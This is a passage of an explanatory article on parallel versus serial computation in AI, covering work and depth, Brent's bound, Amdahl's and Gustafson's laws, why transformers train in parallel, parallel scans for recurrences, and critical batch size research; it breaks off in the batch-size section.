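# Parallel and serial compute in AI: when more processors can stand in for faster ones

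## Work, depth and the limits of speedup

Parallel computing runs many operations of one computation at the same time on different processors, while serial computing runs them one after another on a single processor. Developers train and run modern AI models on large numbers of chips working in parallel, and when they want more computing power they mostly buy more chips, because no one sells a chip that is a thousand times faster. A thousand chips can nearly match such a chip if the computation splits into enough pieces that don't need one another's results. But if every operation needs the result of the one before, only one chip can be in use at a time.

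### Work and depth

Two numbers describe where a computation stands between those extremes. Its *work*, W, is the total number of operations it needs, however they are arranged. Its *depth*, D, is the length of the longest chain of operations in which each must wait for the one before. (Engineers also call this chain the critical path.)

The textbook chapter *Parallel Algorithms*, by Blelloch and Maggs, uses the example of adding 16 numbers, which takes 15 additions in any order. With a running total, the additions happen one after another, so the work and the depth are both 15. Adding the numbers in pairs gives the same sum, with eight additions at once, then four, then two, then one. The work is still 15, but the depth drops to 4. In general, the pairwise method has depth log₂ n, which is about 20 for a million numbers.

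Depth is a property of an algorithm, and a task may have several algorithms with different depths. Zadeh and Santucci (2017), in *CME 323*, a set of Stanford lecture notes, point out that a program written as a running total takes n steps however many processors run it, so extra processors help only if it is rewritten. Sorting is harder to parallelize. Mergesort splits a list in half, sorts both halves in parallel and merges them. If the merge is sequential, the depth grows in proportion to n, and the ratio W/D (which Blelloch and Maggs call the *parallelism* of the algorithm) is only about log n. For a million items that is roughly 20, ignoring constant factors, so a job with millions of operations can make good use of only about twenty processors. A parallel merge reduces the depth to the order of log n · log log n, under a hundred for the same list, for about the same total work. Complexity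 theorists believe that some other problems have no such rewrite.

### Brent's bound

Suppose p identical processors each perform one operation per step. Their running time can't be less than W/p, since p processors do at most p operations in a step, and it can't be less than D, since the longest chain still has to run in order. Brent, in *The Parallel Evaluation of General Arithmetic Expressions* (1974), supplied the matching upper limit. In its usual, slightly loosened form, the result is:

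max(W/p, D) ≤ time ≤ W/p + D

We can prove this by sorting the operations into levels, so that level 1 needs only the inputs, level 2 needs results from level 1, and so on up to level D. Operations on the same level don't depend on one another, so p processors can share them. A level with m operations takes m/p steps, rounded up, which is less than m/p + 1. Summing over all D levels gives a total of at most W/p + D. The extra D comes from the rounding, because each level can end with one step in which some processors are idle.

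The table is for a computation with W = 1,000,000 and D = 1,000. The last column gives the time on processors twice as fast, measured in steps of the original processors.

| Processors | Steps needed | With processors twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 500,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 to 11,000 | 5,000 to 5,500 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 to 2,000 | 500 to 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 to 1,100 | 500 to 550 |
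| 1,000,000 | 1,000 to 1,001 | 500 to 501 |

The first hundred processors greatly shorten the computation. Going from a hundred to ten thousand multiplies the hardware by a hundred but the speed by only about ten, and going from ten thousand to a million saves at most a hundred steps. Making each processor twice as fast halves the time in every row, because it speeds up the steps that must run in sequence as well as those that can run in parallel.

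For this computation, a thousand chips come close to matching one chip that is a thousand times faster. The fast chip would finish in the equivalent of 1,000 ordinary steps, and the thousand ordinary chips would take between 1,000 and 2,000. A chip ten thousand times faster would finish in the equivalent of 100 steps, but ten thousand ordinary chips would still take at least 1,000.

In general, parallel compute can replace serial speed while W/p is much larger than D. How much larger depends on how much waste the buyer will accept. If W/p is ten times D, the running time exceeds the ideal W/p by at most 10%, but it can be up to double the ideal if the two are equal.

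Idle processors also cost money. Blelloch and Maggs argue that the price of a computation is roughly the number of processors multiplied by the time they run. With a hundred processors, the buyer in the example pays for at most 1.1 million processor-steps to complete a million operations. With ten thousand, the buyer pays for at least ten million, so at least nine-tenths of the capacity goes unused. A faster result is sometimes worth the extra money. Blelloch and Maggs give the example of a weather forecast, which is useless if it arrives too late.

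This analysis makes parallel hardware look faster than it is. Brent says he ignores the time spent fetching data and communicating between processors, and Blelloch and Maggs acknowledge that no real machine gives all its processors instant access to a shared memory. They derive a correction for one kind of network, where each step has an extra delay that grows with the logarithm of the number of processors. Because that delay recurs at every step, the D term in the formula adds more time as the machine gets bigger.

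### Amdahl's law and Gustafson's reply

The best-known statement of the limit is older than Brent's. Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, argued against the view that the future lay in connecting many processors together. His paper contains no equations. He observed that about 40% of the instructions executed by programs of the day were "housekeeping", the management of data, which looked sequential. He thought a specialised machine might halve this share but would hardly cut it to a third of its original size. The overhead alone would then limit any parallel machine to five to seven times the sequential rate.

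What people now call Amdahl's law is the general formula. If a share s of the one-processor running time is serial, and the rest divides perfectly, then N processors give

speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

which never exceeds 1/s. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, plots how harsh this is. A program that is just 1% serial runs 91 times faster on 1,024 processors, and no number of processors would make it more than 100 times faster.

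The exact form of Brent's lemma gives a time of D + (W − D)/p, and Amdahl's formula gives the same time when s = D/W. In the example above, s is 0.1%, so the speedup cannot exceed 1,000.

Gustafson's results from a 1,024-processor machine at Sandia National Laboratories, where he worked, seemed to refute Amdahl's law. Three physics programs had serial shares of 0.4 to 0.8%, which by Amdahl's formula should have limited their speedups to roughly 110 to 200. He reported speedups of 1,016 to 1,021.

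The catch (if it is one) is that these are speedups on a bigger problem. Gustafson's point was that outside academic research hardly anyone takes a problem of fixed size and runs it on more and more processors. People who get a larger machine use a finer grid or a more detailed model, and they keep going until the run takes about as long as they are willing to wait. At Sandia the parallel part of the programs grew with the problem while the serial part, such as loading the program, stayed about the same. So he compared the parallel run with the time one processor would have needed for the *enlarged* problem. If s′ is the serial share of the time on the parallel machine, this gives

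scaled speedup = N − (N − 1)s′

which falls gently as s′ rises, where Amdahl's curve plunges.

Putting the same percentage into both formulas makes their disagreement look deeper than it is. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* gives the example of a run on ten processors that spends 60% of its time on serial work. With 60%, Gustafson's formula gives a speedup of 4.6 and Amdahl's gives 1.6. But Amdahl's formula requires the serial share of the running time on a single processor. There the parallel part would take ten times as long, so the serial part would be only 13% of the total, and Amdahl's formula would also give 4.6.

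Amdahl's law describes how much sooner a fixed job can finish with more processors, while Gustafson's law describes how much larger a job can finish in the same time. The larger speedups in Gustafson's law therefore do not mean that a fixed job will finish any sooner.

His optimism also depends on how the problem grows. He lists both the grid resolution and the number of timesteps in a simulation among the things users adjust. More grid points add operations that can run in parallel, but more timesteps lengthen the chain of dependent operations, because each timestep starts from the result of the previous one. On ten thousand processors, the earlier computation with W = 1,000,000 and D = 1,000 takes at most 1,100 steps. With ten times the work at the same depth, it takes at most 2,000 steps. If the depth also grows tenfold, it takes at least 10,000.

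### The stall in clock rates

For several decades most programmers could ignore all this. Processors' clock rates, measured in cycles per second, kept rising, so old programs ran faster on each new machine without being changed. In *The Concurrency Revolution*, Sutter (2005) told programmers that this was over. Intel's clock rates had flattened around the beginning of 2003. On the earlier trend, a new workstation should have had a 10 GHz processor by the time he wrote, but Intel's were at 3.4 GHz. In 2004 the company had delayed and then dropped its plans for a 4 GHz chip.

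Sutter attributes the stall in clock speeds to heat, power consumption and leaking current. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) treats power as the main cause, because higher frequencies demand more of it and chips had reached a level at which further increases made doubtful economic sense. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *A Decade at the Ceiling*, a desktop chip that Intel announced in June 2014, with a base clock of 4.0 GHz, still had only a marginally faster clock than a Pentium 4 from 2004.

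Transistors kept getting cheaper and more numerous, and manufacturers used them to put several processors, or *cores*, on each chip. As Sutter explains, a faster clock speeds up every program, whereas extra cores speed up only programs written to run in parallel. Larger caches, the small fast memories next to the processor, still improved serial speed somewhat for everyone. Amdahl had warned in 1967 that effort on parallel processing is wasted unless sequential speed rises by nearly as much. After 2005 the industry had to pursue parallelism without a comparable rise in sequential speed.

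### Models, chips and two meanings of "fast"

AI has gone further than most fields in using more processors instead of faster ones. Its standard chip is the GPU, or graphics processing unit, which Zadeh and Santucci describe as thousands of simple cores that all perform the same operation at each tick, on different data. The A100, a widely used Nvidia GPU, has a boosted clock of 1.41 GHz, less than half that of the desktop processors Sutter wrote about, and gets its computing power from performing many operations at once.

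Computation in AI is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is one addition or multiplication of numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. A FLOP count measures work but not depth, an omission that *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) criticizes. The paper compares a stack of easy Sudoku puzzles with a single hard one. Both may take the same total computation, but extra processors speed up only the easy stack, because a solver can fill many of its blanks independently, while each blank in the hard puzzle depends on others.

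A language model handles text as *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. It passes each token through a stack of *layers*. Each layer transforms the output of the one below, largely by multiplying it by large tables of numbers. The numbers in those tables are the model's *parameters*.

*Training* sets the model's parameters. The computer runs the model on a *batch* of examples, works out how to change each parameter slightly to reduce the errors, and updates them all. One such update is a *gradient step*. Each step starts from the parameters the previous step produced, so in ordinary training the steps must run one after another, as must the layers within each step. Putting more examples into a batch adds work without lengthening the sequence of operations within a step, and up to a point (the critical batch size) it also reduces the number of steps needed.

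*Inference* is running the finished model, for instance to answer a question. The chain of dependent steps grows with the length of the generated text, because each token depends on the previous one and has to pass through all the layers.

This is why "fast" has more than one meaning for an AI system. *Throughput* is the total work the system finishes per second across all its concurrent tasks. *Latency* is the time one operation or request takes from start to finish. *Serial speed* is how quickly dependent steps follow one another, which for a language model means tokens per second within one reply.

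A chip's clock rate is far higher than the rate at which a model running on it produces tokens. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, a forum post from about 2024, works through the arithmetic for an A100. Even the smallest matrix multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds on that chip, and one large enough to use the hardware well takes about 100. A typical large model of the time had around 100 layers, each with at least two such multiplications in a row, so one token took about 20 milliseconds, or some 28 million clock cycles. That gives 50 tokens per second. The figures are specific to the hardware of that time, but the distinction between clock rate and token rate still applies. The post also notes that a system can process many requests within those 20 milliseconds. If it handles a hundred together, it produces 5,000 tokens per second in total, and each user still receives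 50.

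## Why deep learning makes good use of parallel hardware

A gradient step has a great deal of work and little depth, and most of the work is matrix multiplication. Suppose a text has 4,096 tokens, each represented by a list of 4,096 numbers, and a layer multiplies them by a table of parameters with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. The result has about 17 million entries, each a sum of 4,096 products. None of these 69 billion multiplications depends on another, so they could all happen at once. Adding the products in pairs takes another 12 levels. The depth is therefore 13 and the work is about 137 billion operations, or some ten billion per level. A modern GPU has about 10,000 cores, according to the Stanford dissertation *Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation* (Gonzalez, 2026), so one such product has enough independent operations for a very large cluster.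 This count leaves out the work of moving numbers between chips.

The examples in a batch can also be processed in parallel, because they all use the same parameters, which stay fixed until the step ends. The gradient for the batch is the average of the gradients for the individual examples, so a thousand chips can each take one example, and summing their results in pairs takes only ten more rounds of addition. The arithmetic would allow even larger batches, but the learning problem sets a critical batch size, beyond which adding examples does little to reduce the number of steps needed.

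### Teacher forcing

A language model learns by predicting the next token of existing text. When the model generates text, it must finish each token before starting the next, but during training the whole text is already available. To train the prediction of token 100, the computer gives the model the true tokens 1 to 99, not its own predictions. This is called *teacher forcing*, and *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) credits it with making the training of transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, highly parallelizable. A text of 4,096 tokens provides about 4,096 predictions to train on, and the computer can process them all in one pass. A *mask* prevents each position from using the tokens after it, since otherwise the model could copy the answer. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) notes that the masked computation is equivalent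 to processing the text token by token.

Teacher forcing is much older than the transformer. *Professor Forcing* (2016) traces it to work on recurrent networks by Williams and Zipser in 1989. Those networks, though, still have to process the text one step at a time, even when all of it is known in advance.

### Recurrent networks and transformers

The *recurrent neural network*, or RNN, was the dominant architecture for language until about 2018. It processes a text from left to right and updates a *hidden state*, a list of numbers, at each token. Even if all the tokens are known, it can't compute the hidden state at token 100 before the one at token 99. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out that the training time therefore grows in proportion to the length of the text.

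Suppose the network has 32 stacked recurrent layers and the text has 4,096 tokens. Write (t, l) for the update at token t in layer l. This update needs the results of (t−1, l), the same layer one token earlier, and (t, l−1), the layer below at the same token. The longest chain of dependent updates goes through every token and every layer, so it has 4,096 + 32 − 1 = 4,127 updates. There are 131,072 updates in total, so on average only about 32 can run at the same time.

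In a transformer, an operation called *attention* lets each position draw directly on what the layer below computed for all the earlier positions. No state passes from one token to the next within a layer, so all 4,096 positions in a layer can be computed at once, and the chain is just 32 layers long. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, makes the same comparison in general terms: an attention layer needs a constant number of sequential operations, while a recurrent layer needs a number proportional to the length of the text. (This treats a sum over all positions as one operation. Counting the additions separately adds about 12 levels per layer here.) Computing the gradient means going back through the network, which roughly doubles the depth for both transformers and recurrent networks.

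In exchange, the transformer does extra work. Attention compares every pair of positions, about 17 million pairs per layer in this example (the mask makes nearly half of them unnecessary), and doubling the length of the text quadruples the number of pairs. On a single processor, this trade would not be worthwhile for long texts, but on a GPU, cutting the depth by a factor of 129 usually outweighs the extra work.

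A single RNN update also contains matrix products with millions of independent multiplications, but these don't keep a GPU busy, mainly because the chip has to fetch the parameters from memory. If it processes one token at a time, it uses each parameter only once per fetch, but if it processes 4,096 tokens together, it can use each one 4,096 times. Gschwind, in *AI*, an article on the economics of running models, attributes the efficiency of transformer training to this sharing of computation across tokens. Developers can get some of the same benefit for an RNN by processing many texts side by side. But long texts use so much memory that fewer fit on the chip, which Vaswani and colleagues gave as a reason for abandoning recurrence.

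### Why the advantage disappears in generation

When a transformer generates text, each new token has to wait until the previous one has passed through all 32 layers, so the positions no longer run in parallel:

| Dependent updates for 4,096 tokens and 32 layers | Known text | Generated text |
|---|---|---|
| Stacked recurrent network | 4,127 | 131,072 |
| Transformer | 32 | 131,072 |

The units are rough, since a transformer layer and a recurrent update contain different operations. But during text generation, the transformer loses all its advantage in depth. The recurrent network's depth increases too, because its upper layers can no longer work on one token while the lower layers start on the next. Only the prompt is still quick to process, because all its tokens are known in advance.

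Training runs into the same obstacle whenever it uses text the model generated, as in reinforcement learning. One reason to train this way, which predates large language models, is that a model trained only on true text may produce bland, repetitive or nonsensical output when it has to continue from its own mistakes, according to *Parallel Scheduled Sampling* (2019). One workaround, described in *Parallel Attention Forcing for Machine Translation* (2022), is to make several passes over the whole text, each using the previous pass's output as its input. Each pass processes the whole text in parallel, so the method does more work to reduce the depth.

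*Parallel Token Prediction for Language Models* (2025) tries to reduce the number of sequential steps in generation. Normally the computer draws a random number at each position to select a token from the model's probabilities. If it draws all the random numbers first and supplies them to the model as inputs, the tokens that follow are determined, and a model can in principle learn to output several of them in one call. The paper gives no limit on how many, apart from the model's capacity, but that could be a severe limit in practice because one pass has to replace a computation that used to take several.

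### Parallel scans for linear recurrences

Some recurrences only look serial. Take h_t = a_t · h_(t−1) + b_t, in which each state is a multiple of the previous one plus a constant. Two such steps in a row make another step of the same form. If we write a step as the pair (a, b), then (a₁, b₁) followed by (a₂, b₂) is

(a₂a₁, a₂b₁ + b₂)

and we can compute this without knowing the state that the steps will act on.

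For example, start from h₀ = 1 with the four steps (2, 1), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 1). Going through them in order gives 3, 10, 12 and 25. In the parallel version, one processor combines steps 1 and 2 into (6, 4) while another combines steps 3 and 4 into (2, 5). In the second round, one processor combines these two results into (12, 13), and another combines (6, 4) with step 3 to get (6, 6). Each state is now a single multiplication and addition away from h₀:

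- h₁ = 2 · 1 + 1 = 3
- h₂ = 6 · 1 + 4 = 10
- h₃ = 6 · 1 + 6 = 12
- h₄ = 12 · 1 + 13 = 25

This is called a *parallel scan*, or associative scan. It saves almost nothing with four steps, but the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so 4,096 steps take 12 rounds. The idea goes back at least to 1973, when, according to Gonzalez, Stone devised a version for the ILLIAC IV, an early parallel computer designed to have 256 processors.

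In a neural network, the state is a list of numbers and a is a matrix. The scan must therefore multiply matrices together, which takes far more computation than multiplying a matrix by a state. Mamba, a family of language models with linear recurrences, avoids this by using diagonal matrices, so that each number in the state depends only on its own previous value.

The scan works because two linear steps combine into one linear step that takes no longer to describe. Most other functions get longer when combined. If each step squares the state and adds a constant, ten steps give a polynomial of degree 1,024. Hyafil and Kung showed in the 1970s that recurrences built from ratios of polynomials of degree above one get no comparable speedup in general. Standard RNNs apply a nonlinear function at every step, so for decades researchers assumed they had to run serially.

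### Solving nonlinear recurrences all at once

In 2023 two groups found a way around this. They treated all the hidden states as unknowns in one large system of equations, h_t = f(h_(t−1), x_t) for every t, and solved it with Newton's method. The computer starts with a guess for the whole sequence of states. It replaces f at each position with its linear approximation around the guess, solves the resulting linear recurrence with a parallel scan, and uses the solution as the next guess. Once the guesses converge, they match the states from the serial computation up to rounding error.

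Whether this is worthwhile depends on the number of iterations, which would ideally be three or four. The method never needs more than T iterations for a sequence of length T, because each iteration makes at least one more state exact, beginning with the first. But T iterations would be slower than running the recurrence in order.

*Parallelizing non-linear sequential models over the sequence length* (Lim, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a version called DEER and tested it on a GRU, a common type of RNN, with a sequence of a million steps. When the hidden state was a single number, the time fell from 8.7 seconds to 15 milliseconds. With 64 numbers in the state, the gain was only about 25%, because the matrix products in the scan grow with the cube of the state's size. But for a classification task with sequences of about 18,000 steps, DEER trained a network of GRUs up to 22 times faster,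 in about an hour instead of more than a day.

A state of 64 numbers is far too small for a language model. *Towards Scalable and Stable Parallelization of Nonlinear RNNs* (2024) keeps only the diagonal of each matrix of derivatives, which reduces the computation in each iteration but can require more iterations. In *ParaRNN*, Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) instead redesigned the GRU and the LSTM, another classic RNN, so that each number in the state depends only on its own past, and left other layers to mix the numbers. Three Newton iterations were then enough in every case they tried, and their program ran up to 665 times faster than a naive serial one.

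That let them train nonlinear RNNs with 7 billion parameters, which they compared with a transformer and a Mamba2 model of about the same size. The RNNs did slightly better than the transformer but worse than Mamba2, which is a linear recurrence. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 9.19 for the GRU and 9.16 for the LSTM, against 9.55 for the transformer and 8.62 for Mamba2. The nonlinear RNNs did better than both on some artificial tasks. A single nonlinear layer learned to tell perfectly whether a sequence contained an odd number of ones, while the transformer and Mamba2 layers did little better than chance.

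According to *Predictability Enables Parallelization of Nonlinear State Space Models* (Gonzalez, Kozachkov and colleagues, 2025), whether Newton's method fails depends on whether a small disturbance to the state dies out or grows over time. The paper measures this with the largest *Lyapunov exponent*, the disturbance's average rate of growth. If the exponent is negative, the system is predictable, and under the paper's assumptions the parallel time grows only with the square of log T. If it is positive, the system is chaotic and the number of iterations can approach T.

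In a chaotic system, a guess can satisfy nearly all the equations and still be badly wrong. Suppose the first state is slightly off and every later state follows correctly from it. Only the first equation then has an error, and a tiny one, but the end of the sequence may be far from correct. The size of the errors is therefore a poor guide to how far Newton's method is from the solution.

In one experiment, Newton's method needed 30,000 iterations to simulate 30,000 steps of the Lorenz system, a textbook example of chaos. It needed only three for an *observer* of the same system, a stable second system that reconstructs the first one's state from partial measurements. Another chaotic system, Chua's circuit, took only 697 iterations, so the number doesn't depend only on whether a system is chaotic. On an Nvidia H100 GPU, the parallel method ran predictable RNNs about ten times faster than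 serial evaluation and unpredictable ones about ten times slower.

### The hardware lottery

One explanation for deep learning's fit with GPUs is selection. Researchers had GPUs, so they could run more experiments and train larger models with methods that ran well on them, and those methods got better results. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) uses its title to describe cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

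The usual first example is AlexNet, the image classifier that Krizhevsky and colleagues presented in 2012. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) describes it as the tipping point after which deep learning took advantage of GPUs. The original paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, lists "a very efficient GPU implementation" among the things that made training faster. But AlexNet also had considerably lower error rates than the previous best systems, so it shows that GPUs made a good method practical, not the stronger claim that they made an inferior one win.

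The transformer is a better case because "Attention Is All You Need" explains why it chose attention. It describes the sequential nature of RNNs as a drawback and lists the amount of parallelizable computation among its reasons. Another reason has little to do with hardware. Attention connects distant tokens directly, which makes long-range relationships easier to learn.

If RNNs lost mainly because they were slow to train, they should become competitive once they train in parallel. The results of Danieli and colleagues fit that prediction, but they are only moderate evidence for it. The RNNs in the study used components from Mamba and had simplified states, so they aren't quite the networks that lost in 2018. All the 7-billion-parameter models also scored 23 to 27% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gives 25%, so the comparison is little help in predicting how the architectures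 would differ in a highly capable model.

The opposing view is that learning is parallel by nature and the hardware merely suits it. Gschwind calls the pretraining of transformers "inherently parallel". Using this as an argument against selection is circular, because transformers were chosen partly because they could be trained in parallel. A stronger argument is that any method that adjusts a model to reduce its average error on a large dataset can process many examples independently, because the average is computed from a sum over examples. This was as true of RNNs as it is of transformers, and both also use matrix products.

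I think — no single explanation covers both kinds of parallelism.

The learning problem itself allows many examples to be processed in parallel, but processing the positions within a text in parallel depends on the choice of architecture. The available hardware clearly influenced that choice.

### Could training become serial again?

If selection played a part, a better method that suits GPUs badly might still turn up. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen considers this in *Hardware Hedging Scaling Risks*. He notes that many important problems in scientific computing are highly serial, so deep learning is the exception and might not remain one. He sketches several ways it could change:

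- A new optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates, might learn from far fewer examples or find better solutions, but be hard to spread over many machines.
- Architectures might move back towards RNNs that have no parallel training mode.
- The best results might come from millions or billions of updates on tiny batches, even of one example each, where current training uses hundreds of thousands of updates on large ones.
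- Choosing or creating the best next example might matter so much that large batches of ordinary data add little.

In a serial regime, a training run might occupy a few dozen GPUs, or perhaps a hundred, and the rest of a giant data center couldn't help. Training time would depend on how fast each update ran. Gwern imagines a chip that finishes each update 50 times faster than the best GPU. A run that takes half a year on that chip would take competitors using GPUs 25 years. He puts the probability of a serial regime below 25%. He considers that high enough for companies spending $100 billion or more on GPUs and everything built around them to hedge, for instance by buying options on the very large, fast chips that Cerebras makes.

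Research from 2025 and 2026 on parallel recurrences makes the RNN scenario less likely, because an RNN can now be trained in parallel if it is predictable and its state has a simple enough structure. Gonzalez and colleagues point out that designers can build in predictability from the start. The scenario now requires an RNN that is much better than a transformer and is either chaotic or dependent on dense interactions within a large state. Training a chaotic RNN also tends to be unstable, because the gradient is carried back through the sequence by the same products of derivatives that define the Lyapunov exponent, and in a chaotic network these tend to grow exponentially.

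These results matter much less for the other scenarios, where the serial chain links gradient steps rather than tokens. Gonzalez lists gradient descent among the sequential processes that fit his framework, with the model's parameters as the state. But for a model with 7 billion parameters, the full matrix of derivatives for a single update would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so Newton's method could be used only with drastic approximations. A run that needed billions of small updates would still have to do them one at a time.

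## Batch size: trading more examples per step for fewer steps

A larger batch, meaning more examples per gradient step, gives a more accurate gradient, which allows bigger steps and therefore fewer of them. A developer can use extra chips to process a larger batch and finish training sooner, but beyond the critical batch size, further increases save less and less time. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018) derives a formula for this trade-off from the noise in the gradient.

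### Gradient noise

The goal of training is to reduce the *loss*, the model's average error over all the data. The gradient of the loss, G, has one number per parameter, and moving the parameters slightly in the opposite direction reduces the loss. Computing G exactly would take a pass over the whole dataset, so each step uses the average gradient of a batch of examples. The gradients of single examples vary widely around G. If their average squared distance from G is σ², the average over B independent examples has an expected squared error of σ²/B.

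The *gradient noise scale* is the batch size at which this error is as large as the squared length of G itself:

B_noise = σ² / |G|²

Suppose the squared length of the true gradient, |G|², is 1 and the total variance of the per-example gradients, σ², is 1,000. With 10 examples in the batch, the squared error is 100 times |G|², and the step goes in a mostly random direction. With 1,000 examples, the two are equal. With 100,000, the squared error is 1% of |G|², so adding another 100,000 examples would hardly change the step.

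To turn this into a number of steps, take the simplest case. The loss curves upward equally in every direction, with curvature h, and each step moves the parameters by ε times the estimated gradient (plain *stochastic gradient descent*, or SGD). On average, a step then changes the loss by

−ε|G|² + ½hε²(|G|² + σ²/B)

The negative term is the progress, and the positive term is the cost of overshooting, which grows with the noise. A noisier gradient therefore calls for a smaller ε. With the best choice of ε, the loss falls by

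(|G|² / 2h) × 1 / (1 + B_noise/B)

With an exact gradient it would fall by |G|²/2h. So it takes 1 + B_noise/B noisy steps to make as much progress as one exact step. Adding this up over a whole run, with a suitable average of the noise scale, gives

S = S_min (1 + B_crit/B)

E = E_min (1 + B/B_crit)

Here S is the number of steps needed to reach a given loss, and S_min is the number needed with exact gradients. E is the number of examples processed, and E_min is the number needed with very small batches. The formula for E follows from the one for S because E = B × S. The critical batch size, B_crit, equals E_min/S_min, and the theory predicts it will be close to the averaged noise scale.

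| Batch size | Steps, relative to the minimum | Examples, relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 × B_crit | 11 | 1.1 |
| B_crit | 2 | 2 |
| 10 × B_crit | 1.1 | 11 |
| 100 × B_crit | 1.01 | 101 |

Suppose the developer adds chips in proportion to the batch size, so that every step takes the same time. Going from a tenth of the critical size to the critical size makes the run 5.5 times faster for 1.8 times the compute. Going from there to ten times the critical size makes it another 1.8 times faster, for 5.5 times the compute. A further tenfold increase in batch size shortens the run by 8% and takes 9.2 times the compute.

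Unlike the waste in Brent's bound, where surplus processors sit idle, this waste occurs while every chip is busy. Utilization may look excellent, but most of the arithmetic refines a gradient that was already accurate enough. S_min stays fixed and sets the minimum depth of the run.

McCandlish and colleagues themselves refer to the "many unfounded assumptions" in the derivation. It assumes SGD, whereas language models usually train with Adam, an optimizer that rescales the update for each parameter separately. It also considers only one step at a time and assumes a well-tuned step size. The assumption that curvature is equal in every direction is unrealistic too. Without it, the noise scale becomes a ratio with both the noise and the signal weighted by curvature, which takes much more compute to measure. So researchers usually measure σ²/|G|² and hope that it's close enough.

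### Early measurements

To test the theory, McCandlish and colleagues trained models on a range of tasks, from reading handwritten digits to playing the strategy game Dota 2. For most tasks, they trained at many batch sizes, tuned the step size for each, and counted the steps and examples needed to reach a given performance. They fitted the curve to these counts to find the critical batch size, then compared it with the noise scale, which they could measure in a single run.

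| Task | Measured critical batch size | Noise scale |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (images) | 200 | 900 |
| ImageNet photographs (images) | 15,000 | 30,000 |
| Reproducing pictures of house numbers (images) | 40 | 2 |
| Predicting text with a recurrent network (tokens) | 100,000 | 150,000 |
| Dota 2, one player against one (frames) | 3,000,000 | 300,000 |

The noise scale is right to within a factor of two for photographs and text, but it is 4.5 times too high for handwritten digits, 20 times too low for house numbers and 10 times too low for Dota 2. That is accurate enough to distinguish a task that can use dozens of examples per step from one that can use millions, but not to choose a batch size for an expensive run. The predicted shape of the trade-off curve was more accurate than the predicted location of its bend.

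The critical size also grew during training. In the text task, it rose from about 700 tokens near the start to 100,000. The formula for the noise scale suggests that this happens because the gradient shrinks as the model improves, while the scatter between examples stays about the same. At the same loss, larger recurrent networks had about the same noise scale as smaller ones. They reached higher values only because they reached lower losses.

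Shallue and colleagues studied the same relationship independently in *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training* (2018). They found that doubling the batch at first halves the number of steps, then saves less and less, and finally saves nothing. The batch sizes at which these changes happen vary enormously between models and datasets. With careful tuning at each batch size, they found no evidence for the worry that large batches produce models that do worse on new data.

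### Growth with data

Larger language models usually train on more text, so if the critical batch size rises with scale, the cause could be either model size or the amount of text. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, separated the two effects. They trained transformers with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters on web text, using Adam and batches of 64 to 16,384 sequences, each 512 tokens long. For each model they set a target loss, usually the loss reached with batches of 256 sequences after about 20 tokens per parameter. That ratio, known as "Chinchilla", makes roughly the best use of a given amount of training compute. Then they counted the steps needed to reach the same loss at other batch sizes.

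When model and data grew together, the critical size grew too, from about 740 sequences for the smallest model to about 2,500 (1.3 million tokens) for the largest. When the researchers held the data at 3.07 billion tokens and varied only the model, the critical size hardly changed. The fitted exponent was 0.087, so a model ten times larger could use a batch only 1.2 times larger. When they held the model at 302 million parameters and varied the data, the critical size grew about as much as it had when both grew. Making a model deeper had the same effect on the critical size as making it wider.

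Their definition of "critical" is stricter than the one in the formulas above. It allows 20% more examples than perfect proportionality would need, whereas training at B_crit takes twice the minimum number of examples. For the 1.2-billion-parameter model, their fitted curve puts E_min/S_min at about 11,000 sequences, over four times the figure they call critical. Published critical batch sizes are therefore hard to compare without checking the definition. The growth rate is less sensitive to this choice, with an exponent of 0.48 for a 10% allowance and 0.44 for a 50% allowance.

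For the 20% definition, the fitted law is

B ≈ 22.91 × D^0.47

where B is in sequences of 512 tokens and D is the amount of training data in millions of tokens. (The paper gives the unit as billions, but its forecasts match the formula only if D is in millions.) Other researchers have put the law to use. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes experiments on 1 to 152 billion tokens that took their batch sizes from it, with a safety margin of 20%.

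Because the exponent is below one, more data still means more steps. With ten times the data, the batch can be about three times as large (10^0.47), and the number of steps rises about 3.4 times (10^0.53). If the model also grows tenfold, the total computation grows a hundredfold. The run then has about 3.4 times as many steps, each with about 29 times as much work, so nearly all the growth is in work that chips can share.

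The law may not hold for much larger runs, though. It is based on runs of at most about 25 billion tokens. Extrapolating it to 15 trillion tokens, 600 times as many, gives a batch of about 28 million tokens and more than half a million steps, but the paper contains no measurements near that scale.

Zhang and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for both findings. As a network gets wider, the course of its training depends less and less on its width, so the best batch size should stop depending on width too. For the effect of data, they analyze a much simpler problem, fitting a linear model by SGD. If most of the remaining error comes from noise in the data, the critical batch size grows as a power of the amount of data. If it comes mostly from patterns the model hasn't yet learned, the critical batch size is one example, because any larger batch leaves too few steps for the same amount of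 data.

### Measuring in the middle of a run

In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured the limit at different points in training. They used the 1- and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo, a family of language models with public training data and intermediate checkpoints. From each checkpoint, they trained several copies of the model for 2 billion more tokens, using different batch sizes and adjusting the learning rate (which controls the size of each step). They defined the critical batch size as the largest one whose loss stayed within 0.01 of the loss with smaller batches.

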